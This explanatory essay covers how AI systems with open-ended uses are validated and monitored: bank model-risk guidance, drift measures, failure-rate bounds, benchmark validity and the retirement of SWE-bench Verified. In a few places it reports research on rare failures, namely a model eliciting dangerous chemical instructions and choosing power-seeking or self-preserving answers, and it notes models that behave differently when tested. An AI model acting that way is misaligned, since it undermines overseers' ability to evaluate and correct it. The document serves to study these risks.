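# Validating and Monitoring AI Systems with Open-Ended Uses

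## What do validation, approval and monitoring assume about a system's scope?

Organisations that rely on a statistical model or an AI system usually validate, approve and monitor it. Validation means checking, independently of the builders, that the system is fit for its use, and finding its limits. Approval is the decision to allow its use, with any conditions. Monitoring means checking after deployment that the system still performs acceptably and that people use it as approved. Banks have a detailed written version of this practice, called model risk management, under which they also list the quantitative models they use.

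Validation, approval and monitoring all refer to the system's scope, which is the set of uses, inputs, users and actions for which it is meant to work. A system is bounded if someone can list its uses and its kinds of input and output before deployment. Many newer AI systems are open-ended, meaning nobody can complete such a list. A large language model will produce text in reply to almost any written request. An agent, an AI system that plans steps and uses software tools to carry out a task, can also take actions that nobody listed beforehand.

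The definition of validation assumes that a system has a specific use. *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". NIST took the wording from ISO 9000, the international quality standard. Under this definition, a system without a specific intended use has no requirements to check.

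### A loan model, from its purpose to its drift

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether applicants for a personal loan will default within twelve months. US practice for such models developed around guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued on 4 April 2011. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, which is the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

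The developers start by stating the model's purpose, which is to estimate the probability that an applicant for an unsecured loan of up to, say, $30,000 will default within twelve months, so that loan officers can accept, decline or price applications. The bank enters this in its model inventory. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in the version of the 2011 text that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted in 2017, lists what an entry should include: the products the model is for, its expected usage, any restrictions, its inputs and their sources, its outputs, the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. The bank can complete the whole entry before it makes any loans using the model.

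Next, the developers fit the model to loans from 2021 and 2022 and test it on loans from 2023. This is called out-of-time testing. It is a harder test than using borrowers held back from the same years, because interest rates, unemployment and the bank's own customers may have changed in between. By the end of 2024, the bank knows whether each 2023 borrower defaulted within twelve months and can compare that outcome with the model's prediction.

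Banks usually make the comparison by rating grade, a group of borrowers with similar predicted risk. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, a staff paper of the European Banking Authority, describe the most common tool, the binomial test. Take a grade with $n$ borrowers and a predicted probability of default $PD$. The test rejects the prediction as too low if the observed default rate reaches

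$$p^{*} \approx PD + \Phi^{-1}(q)\sqrt{\frac{PD\,(1-PD)}{n}}$$

Here $q$ is the confidence level, and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, is about 1.645 at 95%. The square root gives the scatter that chance alone would produce, which shrinks as the grade grows. An example from Casellina and colleagues has the same error in three grades of different size:

| Borrowers | Predicted default rate | Observed rate | Pass mark | Result |
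|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.83% | 0.92% | 1.50% | passes |
| 3,000 | 0.83% | 0.92% | 1.10% | passes |
| 50,000 | 0.83% | 0.92% | 0.90% | fails |

Casellina and colleagues ran the test on 2,250 grade-level observations from 45 EU banks, covering loans to small and medium-sized companies between 2017 and 2024. It flagged 16.7% of exposures (the amounts at risk) as having default predictions that were too low. But the test assumes that defaults are independent, when in fact a recession causes many borrowers to default together, and bad years tend to follow bad years. After the researchers corrected for both effects, the share fell to about 3%. A small change in a prediction can also change the result. In one grade, a bank predicted a default rate of 1.54% and 166 of 9,493 borrowers (1.75%) defaulted, so about €29 billion of lending counted as miscalibrated. A prediction 0.036 percentage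 points higher would have passed. Validation therefore takes judgement even when a model has only one number to check and there are years of undisputed outcomes to check it against.

The validators neither built the model nor will use it, and they have no stake in the verdict. They review the developers' tests, try extreme inputs to find where the model becomes unreliable, and compare it with alternatives. Under the FDIC text, a bank that finds significant deficiencies should forbid use of the model, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed. If they are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Approval of the loan model might limit it to personal loans of up to $30,000 in the home market and require a review in twelve months. These limits are easy to enforce because software can check each one against the application form.

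Once the model is live, the bank must wait a year to learn how each new group of borrowers turned out. Meanwhile it looks for drift, a change over time in the system's inputs, behaviour or performance. The usual measure for inputs is the population stability index. An analyst sorts applicants into bins, by income for instance, and compares each bin's share today (actual) with its share when the developers built the model (expected):

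$$PSI = \sum_{\text{bins}} (\text{actual} - \text{expected}) \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual}}{\text{expected}}\right)$$

Suppose half the original applicants earned below some income, and 60% of applicants now do. The bin below that income contributes (0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.018. The bin above it contributes (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.022. The index is the sum, about 0.04.

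Under the usual thresholds, that is no cause for concern. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis, who treated a value under 0.10 as stable, 0.10 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and anything above 0.25 as a material change that may require rebuilding the model. If two bins start out equal, the split would have to reach about 66/34 to cross the lower threshold and 74/26 to cross the upper one.

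Neither threshold accounts for sample size. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers in ten bins, with no change in the population, the index exceeded 0.25 about 24% of the time. With 500 borrowers and a shift whose true index was 0.1, it exceeded 0.25 in 0.03% of runs. The false alarms are plainly a fault, but missing the shift is a fault only if a bank would want to rebuild its model over a change of that size.

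Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, address this problem by giving the index a standard error. They can do so because the index has the same formula as the Jeffreys divergence, a long-established statistical measure. In the 60/40 example, their formula gives 0.04 ± 0.056 with 100 applicants in each period, which is indistinguishable from no change. With 10,000 in each, it gives 0.04 ± 0.006, which is small but real drift. In the loan data they studied, the index for the number of credit inquiries spiked in April 2020 because lockdown had cut applications to as few as 82 in a week. From May the index held at a lower level with error bars that excluded zero, and only this persistent shift called for action.

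The index also misses changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, call this concept drift and distinguish it from data drift, a change in the inputs. If people on a given income start defaulting twice as often, the income bins will not change. To detect concept drift, Sudjianto and Zhang match new borrowers to similar ones in the development data and compare the model's errors on the two groups. If the errors differ even between similar borrowers, the relationship has changed. The method needs outcomes, so for a model that predicts twelve months ahead, the warning comes late. Banks therefore also revalidate on a schedule, often quarterly or annually, and after events such as a sharp change in interest rates.

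### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026 the three US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance is shorter and looser. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC told banks that failure to comply will not in itself bring supervisory criticism. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 sets no minimum interval.

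Both versions define a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". The 2026 definition adds the word "complex" and excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules, and a footnote places generative and agentic AI outside the guidance. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also defines a model as a quantitative method, but allows qualitative output.

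Under both versions, development begins with a clear statement of purpose, and validation has three components. The evaluation of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, data and assumptions. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, as in the binomial test. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

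The agencies treat use outside a model's stated purpose separately because they count misuse, as well as error, as a source of model risk. Even a sound model can do harm if it is misapplied. Their 2011 guidance called for monitoring to verify that "any extension of the model beyond its original scope is valid". In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe it as sound practice for a bank extending a model's use to consider additional analysis of the new use and its limitations, and to review the existing controls. If the bank in the example wanted to score small businesses with its personal-loan model, somebody would have to propose the new use, and validators would review the model again.

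### What the steps take for granted

The procedure works for the loan model because of facts about the model that hardly anyone at the bank would think to write down.

1. *The uses can be listed.* The statement of purpose, the inventory entry and the conditions of approval are all lists of uses. The rule on extended use also depends on this, since a bank can recognise a new use only by its absence from the list.
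2. *The test data resemble the real inputs.* A result on 2023 borrowers is evidence about 2026 borrowers only so far as the two groups are alike. The 2011 guidance had banks check that development data were reasonably representative of their own portfolio or market, and the population stability index is a way of repeating that check every week.
3. *A right answer eventually becomes known.* After twelve months a borrower has defaulted or has not. There is a gap even here, because applicants whom the bank turned down never get the chance to default on its loan, but for everyone who borrowed the record fills in by itself.
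4. *The system stays the same between reviews.* An annual validation certifies the model for the year ahead only if the model in December is the one the validators examined in January.
5. *Changes are visible.* In the FDIC text, only approved parties may alter a model's code, and the bank logs every change so that auditors can trace it. Changes in the applicants show up too, because the application form has fixed fields and analysts can count what arrives in each.

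None of these conditions holds perfectly for bank models. The 2011 guidance acknowledges that banks might inadvertently use a model outside the circumstances it was designed for as customer behaviour changes, and that data might be too scarce for full validation before first use. For these cases it recommends compensating controls, such as limits on the model's use and warnings to senior management. Such controls suit a system that meets most of the conditions but falls short on one.

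Krishan Sharma, who leads model risk management teams at Citigroup, wrote *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* for the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) shortly before the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. Sharma (2026) argued that the guidance implicitly assumed bounded scope, stable parameters and decision paths that someone could reconstruct afterwards. These assumptions held for credit scoring, stress testing and market risk. They hold less well when a system adapts or starts actions on its own, because its behaviour can change materially between validations without any formal redevelopment to trigger a new one.

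Sharma wanted to keep the guidance but revise it. Sharma argued that governance, independent validation and "effective challenge" (criticism by informed people with the standing to get a model changed) remain sound principles, and that dropping the framework would leave a regulatory vacuum just as banks put opaque systems into core decisions. The article proposed supplementing periodic validation with continuous monitoring and controls on use, paying attention to the risk that many banks depend on the same few AI vendors, and setting clearer expectations about how much explanation of a complex model is enough. Seven weeks later, the agencies kept the principles for conventional models but left the systems that worried Sharma out of scope.

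Sharma bases this diagnosis on professional experience and presents no data. Others have reached similar conclusions by argument. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes the premise as an expectation that a validated model will give stable, auditable outputs from one review to the next. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) examine the inventory form line by line. They argue that an agent's purpose can change when someone edits its standing instructions, its inputs include whatever other systems send back, its outputs include sequences of actions, and its validation status can become outdated when an outside supplier updates the underlying model. Because these facts depend on how the agent later operates, a bank cannot record them when it registers the agent.

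SR 11-7 expected banks to adjust models regularly and test each adjustment, so it is a little unfair to describe it as a framework for static models. It did assume that each adjustment is a distinct event, with a date and a person responsible. Sharma's emphasis on systems that learn in use also misses a simpler case. Even if a language model's parameters never change, the loan model's procedure doesn't cover it when users make requests that nobody tested.

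### Four ways to be open-ended

"Open-ended" can describe a system's inputs, outputs, uses or actions, and a system may be open in one of these and bounded in the others.

Inputs are open when users or other systems can supply material of any kind, such as free text, documents or images. Outputs are open when the system composes its answer and does not pick from a fixed set or return a number. Uses are open when people can turn the system to purposes that its maker did not declare. Actions are open when the system itself chooses what to do in other software, in combinations nobody laid down. Some simple cases show how the four come apart:

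| System | Inputs | Outputs | Uses | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default model | bounded | bounded | bounded | bounded |
| Sorter that puts customers' letters into ten complaint categories | open | bounded | bounded | bounded |
| Writer that turns fixed account fields into an explanatory letter | bounded | open | bounded | bounded |
| Credit score on sale to any buyer | bounded | bounded | open | bounded |
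| Text-only general assistant for staff | open | open | open | bounded |
| Agent that resolves failed payments, choosing its own steps | open | open | bounded | open |

Staff can validate the complaint sorter much as they would the loan model, by labelling a few thousand letters by hand, computing an error rate and setting a pass mark. But they can't be sure that next month's letters will resemble the labelled ones. By contrast, the letter writer's inputs are as orderly as the loan model's, but many different letters would be acceptable, and nothing that happens twelve months later will show which was correct. The credit score is neither generative nor new, but it too has open uses. A landlord can buy a score that its makers validated for lending and use it to choose tenants.

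Errors in open actions are more serious because they take effect before anyone reviews them. A bank could easily record the payments agent's one declared purpose in its inventory, but a validator could not tell from the entry which accounts the agent might debit, or in what order, to fulfill that purpose. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats this as normal for agentic AI, where the analyst cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance.

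Whether a model changes over time is a separate matter from all four. Narayanan and Nagaraj include suppliers' unannounced updates among the properties that set agents apart, but a vendor could also retrain a plain credit score every week, and validators would still have a complete list of its uses. If a bank ran a general assistant for years on a frozen copy of its model, validators would still have no such list.

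## Why can an open-ended system not be tested in the usual way?

A bank can test its loan model on past borrowers because it expects future borrowers to resemble them. Testers could do the same for a language model if they could sample at random from the requests that users will send. But even if they could, and graders could reliably tell a bad free-text answer from a good one, a test would establish less than its result suggests.

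### What a clean test run establishes

Say testers put $n$ independent requests to a system and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medicine relies on it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns reviewers that a count of zero does not show a treatment to be harmless. Reviewers should also ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how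 long.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A system that handles ten million requests a day could therefore still fail 10,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of traffic, and someone would have to grade every answer. The tests must also be independent. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that requests often share a user, an incident or a set of retrieved documents, so 2,000 responses can carry much less information than 2,000 independent trials.

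More testing at least reduces the problem of volume. It does nothing about a change in use. Suppose that after launch 2% of the traffic comes from a use nobody tested, such as summarising legal contracts, and that the system fails on 30% of those requests. Even if the other 98% stays within the bound, the overall failure rate could be

$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 30\% \approx 0.7\%$$

That is seven times the bound, or about 70,000 failures a day. The testers ran enough tests but drew them from the wrong population. Three million clean tests on the old uses would have made the first term almost zero, but the total would still be 0.6%. If people had already been summarising contracts when the testers drew their sample, about 60 of the 3,000 tests would have been contracts, and about 18 of those would have failed.

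Let $w$ be the share of requests that come from untested uses. Nobody knows how often those requests fail, so a cautious assessor has to allow that all of them might. After $n$ tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate then rises from $3/n$ to $(1-w)\times 3/n + w$. To keep it below 0.2% after 3,000 such tests, the assessor would have to know that untested uses will make up less than about 0.1% of future requests.

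### The operational profile

Software engineers call the missing information an operational profile, which specifies a program's inputs and how often each occurs. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories and colleagues developed the idea in a 1987 book. According to *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996), its original purpose was to make tests, and therefore measurements of reliability, as realistic as possible.

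Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, explain how to test software using an operational profile. Any sizeable program has far more combinations of inputs than anyone could try, so they test a sample. Before testing starts, engineers specify what counts as a significant failure, the operational profile, and the failure rate they want to establish, with a confidence level. Testers then choose cases in proportion to their frequencies in the profile and continue until the results support the target. When a company buys software, it agrees on the profile with the supplier, and the acceptance test samples from that profile.

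The overall failure rate is then the sum of each use's failure rate, weighted by its share of the traffic. The 0.7% above is such a sum for two uses. The weights can matter more than the number of faults. Zhao recalls a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Fixing a hundred such faults would prevent about 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

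Several researchers have recently applied the idea to language models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. Under this definition, a model's reliability depends on how it is used. In their experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Its average score would be about 84% for a user whose questions are 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, and about 62% for a user with the opposite mix.

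The makers of a cash machine can write the profile before launch, because the machine has a menu and existing machines have usage records. Nobody can do this for a general assistant. Its list of uses has no end, and how often each use occurs depends on the release, since people try things and keep doing what works. Even a use that is on the list covers many different inputs. Zhao cites an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, in which changing a prompt's formatting without changing its meaning moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A profile with one line for "answer a billing question" would not show such variation.

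After launch, usage logs can supply some of the missing information. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which covers systems of several language-model agents, sorts logged requests into a fixed number of kinds and estimates each kind's share as an interval that narrows as the log grows. The analyst still has to fix the kinds beforehand. A category for "everything else" helps a little, and the rule of three applies to it too. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests from last month all fit the named kinds, the rest made up less than 0.1% of that month's traffic, but this bound doesn't cover later months. An organisation deciding whether to approve the system also has no logs of real use unless it has run a trial with a small group, whose habits may differ from those of other users.

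### Forecasting rare failures from small test sets

The rule of three uses only the fact that no test failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, get more information from the same tests. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may answer it on the next attempt. The researchers therefore measure an elicitation probability for every test request, which is the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when no test fails, these probabilities show that some requests came closer to failing than others.

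Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. To forecast those probabilities, the researchers convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, they expect the top score to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the size of the deployment.

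In terms of probabilities, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in requests divides the exponent by a constant. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a division by 1.5, so the worst of 10,000 requests should have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%. An ordinary pass-or-fail test on the first thousand requests would very probably have found nothing.

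In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to extract instructions for making it. The researchers used a small part as the test set and the rest as a simulated deployment. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% of their forecasts of the worst request were that close. Forecasts that are too low give developers false comfort. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

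They also tested for misaligned actions by checking whether any of 100,000 system prompts would lead Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. System prompts are the standing instructions that fit a model to an application such as sales or medical advice. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

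A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can warn a developer that a behaviour absent from testing will probably appear in use, though it would be too imprecise for pricing loans. The evidence is narrower than the headline figure suggests. Most of the misuse forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation to work out. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed on more than half of attempts. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, whereas real ones can be millions of times larger.

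All of this assumes that test requests and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past requests will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses as models improve. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would also break the assumption. In the contract example, their method would extrapolate accurately for the old uses but give no warning about contracts. The method does much to solve the problem of volume, but does not address the problem of shifting use.

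### What a benchmark score measures

Since developers cannot sample future use, they mostly report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Any claim that goes beyond those tasks depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the quality people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

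The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, shows how a test can fall short. Contestants take it without calculators, and the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that a model's score on it would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle. The score is accurate for the exam, but it is a mistake to report it as a measure of "mathematical reasoning".

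Much of the current criticism of benchmarks goes back to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), which objected to AI researchers treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress towards general ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticism, quotes the 2021 paper as calling it "ultimately dangerous and deceptive" to present a dataset as general-purpose, partly because false impressions of performance can lead people to misuse a model. The objection is close to the one about operational profiles, since a benchmark is a sample and no one can sample from "everything".

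In a study by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

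*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from the same review that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because a benchmark may be valid even if its makers published no evidence of validity. Some users also only want to know whether this month's version of a model is worse than last month's. Zhao defends benchmarks for that purpose and for finding faults. Hard, curated problems are good at exposing weaknesses, but because they are hard and curated, they are a poor way to estimate how often an ordinary user will meet those weaknesses.

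*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) tries to measure validity using correlations between benchmark scores. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish them from benchmarks of other abilities (discriminant validity). This can show that a group of tests shares a common factor. An organisation that wants to approve a system also needs to know whether the score predicts performance in deployment, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) discusses as predictive validity.

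The same paper stresses content validity, which means covering the whole quality being tested, not just the part that is easy to measure. It cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliability of performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, so averaging every public benchmark in that collection would provide no information about those three capabilities.

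### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well AI writes software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes its 500 tasks, each based on a real problem report from one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code, makes a change, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. The benchmark's makers took more care than most. OpenAI published it in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, with three experts checking each one, and discarded the defective tasks.

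On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Its engineers had audited 138 tasks that one of its models could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests accepted only a solution containing a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. Tests in other tasks checked for features nobody had requested. The second reason was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes, in some cases from little more than a task's identifier.

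The two findings together make high scores hard to interpret. OpenAI judged about 82 flawed tasks, 16% of the benchmark, to be extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. A model that solved only the other tasks would score about 84%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a top score of 97% as of 1 September, by Claude Opus 5, and the company has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have reached the ceiling. To score 97%, a model must pass most of the flawed tasks. Either the models have memorized what the tests require, or the flaws are less of an obstacle than OpenAI's reviewers thought, and we cannot tell which from the score. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

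The score also depends on how the model is tested. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold (the software a model uses to read and edit the code), its test environment, and its limits on how much text a model could process. The same models then scored significantly higher.

Even when a model passes a benchmark without cheating, its work may not be good enough to use. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four active maintainers, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, to review changes that the automatic grader had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. The sample covers only 95 of the 500 tasks, but a pass was supposed to indicate that maintainers would accept the change.

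OpenAI had recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated from another audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation was made.

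Better benchmarks could avoid many of these faults. But even a perfect version of SWE-bench would measure only repairs to twelve Python projects. A bank that wanted an AI system to maintain its payments software would have to show separately that the result applied to that software.

### Can anyone show that an unscoped system is safe?

Some critics think better tests will not solve the problem because it lies in the systems themselves. Gebru and Torres, writing in *First Monday*, make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with very broad abilities. In their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they contrast systems with specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard principles, with undefined systems, which "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead.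 Much of their paper traces the intellectual history of AGI to eugenics, but the argument about testing does not depend on that history. In a December 2025 podcast, Bender and Hanna credited Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others with a blunter version, that AGI is "unscoped technology, and therefore an invalid engineering goal".

Heidy Khlaaf, who approaches the problem from safety engineering, reaches a similar diagnosis. In a thread about her work, she wrote that machine-learning models lack defined operating envelopes, and that they have so many possible applications that their risks have become intractable to evaluate. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes an operational design domain for AI as the remedy. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. Claytex's *Understanding Operational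 Design Domain to create Informed Safety in Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* quotes the industry standard, whose examples include geography, time of day and type of road. Aviation researchers also want operational design domains for AI components in aircraft, as in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

An operational design domain sets the limits of a system's use, whereas an operational profile also gives the frequency of each kind of use within those limits. Assessors need these frequencies to calculate a failure rate. Limits can prevent untested use if they are enforced. For example, if a car's self-driving mode is disabled at night, there is no untested night driving, and $w$ in the earlier formula is zero for that condition. A car can enforce such limits by checking the time and its position, but a language model has no equally dependable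 way to detect that a request is outside its domain.

The sceptical argument is that showing a system is safe means showing that harmful failures are rare enough under the conditions it will meet, which requires a description of those conditions. An unscoped system has no such description, so on this view no quantity of test results can show that it is safe. The untested share $w$ was only 2% in the contract example, but nothing limits it when a system has no scope at all.

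Society also accepts people after limited testing. A driving examiner watches a learner for a short while, on a route that need not be statistically representative of everyday driving, and a learner who passes may then drive on roads the test did not cover. This works because examiners have long experience of how human skill carries over, and know that someone who can join one motorway can join another. Assessors have much less reason to assume this of language models. Changing the layout of the test questions moved one older model's score by 76 percentage points, which would not happen with a human candidate. Newer models may well be steadier, but assessors would have to establish that for each model they assess. A fault in a model can also harm more people than one bad driver can, because it recurs in every copy that receives the same kind of request.

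No one has shown that licensed drivers are safe in the sceptics' sense either. Society lets them drive and limits the damage with speed limits, insurance and the power to take licences away. The comparison with people is a good argument that a system may be acceptable even if no one has shown it to be safe, but it does not show that the system is safe.

General-purpose tools such as spreadsheets are a closer comparison in one respect, because nobody lists their uses. But the sum of a column is right or wrong whatever the figures are for, so the maker can test the function against its specification without knowing what buyers will add up. For a language model, "answer the request well" is not a specification of that kind, because what counts as a good answer depends on the use. The spreadsheet example does refute a cruder version of the sceptical argument, in which unlisted uses alone make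 a product untestable. By that reasoning, ordinary computers would be untestable too.

The strongest reply is that organisations deploy particular services, and a service can be much narrower than the model inside it. Safety engineers have always worked at this level. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes six decades of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, hold that every safety case should describe the domain and environmental limits the system will operate within.

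Zhao gives the example of a customer-support service that uses a language model to answer billing questions. The model can read a restricted account summary and the company's policy documents, and it can recommend passing a case to a person, but it cannot change an account. The unit of assessment is one conversation about a billing dispute. A serious failure is materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is settled. The company will accept the service only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. In the example, the estimated rate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance.

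A company could pay for enough testing to close that gap. If testers found 27 serious failures in 1,500 independent conversations, the rate would again be 1.8% and the upper bound would fall just under 2.5%. The restriction on account changes also rules out some failures without any testing, because the service cannot move money, whatever a customer types, as long as the access controls hold.

Zhao presents this as a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated the whole method. The method also leaves out full agents, for which an assessor would have to judge intermediate actions and side effects as well as the final answer. The support service has a limited purpose and limited permissions, but customers can still type anything into it. The claim holds only while the customers and the mix of requests remain like those the company sampled.

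This reply depends on giving the service a scope, which concedes the sceptics' main premise. It is close to Khlaaf's proposal and fits Gebru and Torres's advice to work on defined tasks. The sceptics' objection still applies to a company that sells one model for any purpose, or a bank that gives all its staff a general assistant. Such an organisation can test the uses it thinks of and bound the failure rate for each, but it has no such bound for the uses its customers or staff will find next.

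## What do validators measure when the output is free text?

Assessors could test Zhao's billing-support service because it had one purpose and few permissions. Many office tools are similar. One example is an assistant that uses a bank's policy documents to answer staff questions on matters such as gifts, expenses and opening accounts. Software searches the documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation. Staff can type anything and the answers are free text, but the declared use is narrow.

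Bank staff may act on what they read from a generative AI productivity tool, even if the tool puts no figures into the bank's accounts. *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (2025) gives this as a reason for UK banks to validate such tools under SS1/23, the PRA's statement on model risk management. It proposes writing tests for each use case, with data from the same field, to find subtle errors.

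Much of the public detail on such tests comes from Singapore. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a project in which outside firms tested 17 generative applications. The foundation is a subsidiary of a government body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which drew on the project to write a voluntary guide, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

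### Building the test

Validators start by listing what staff will use the assistant for and what could go wrong with each use. IMDA suggests checking every common use against five risks (inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to hostile prompts) and testing wherever the consequences would be material. For example, an employee who looks up a rule might get the wrong limit or miss an exception, and one who asks for a summary might see a policy meant only for fraud investigators.

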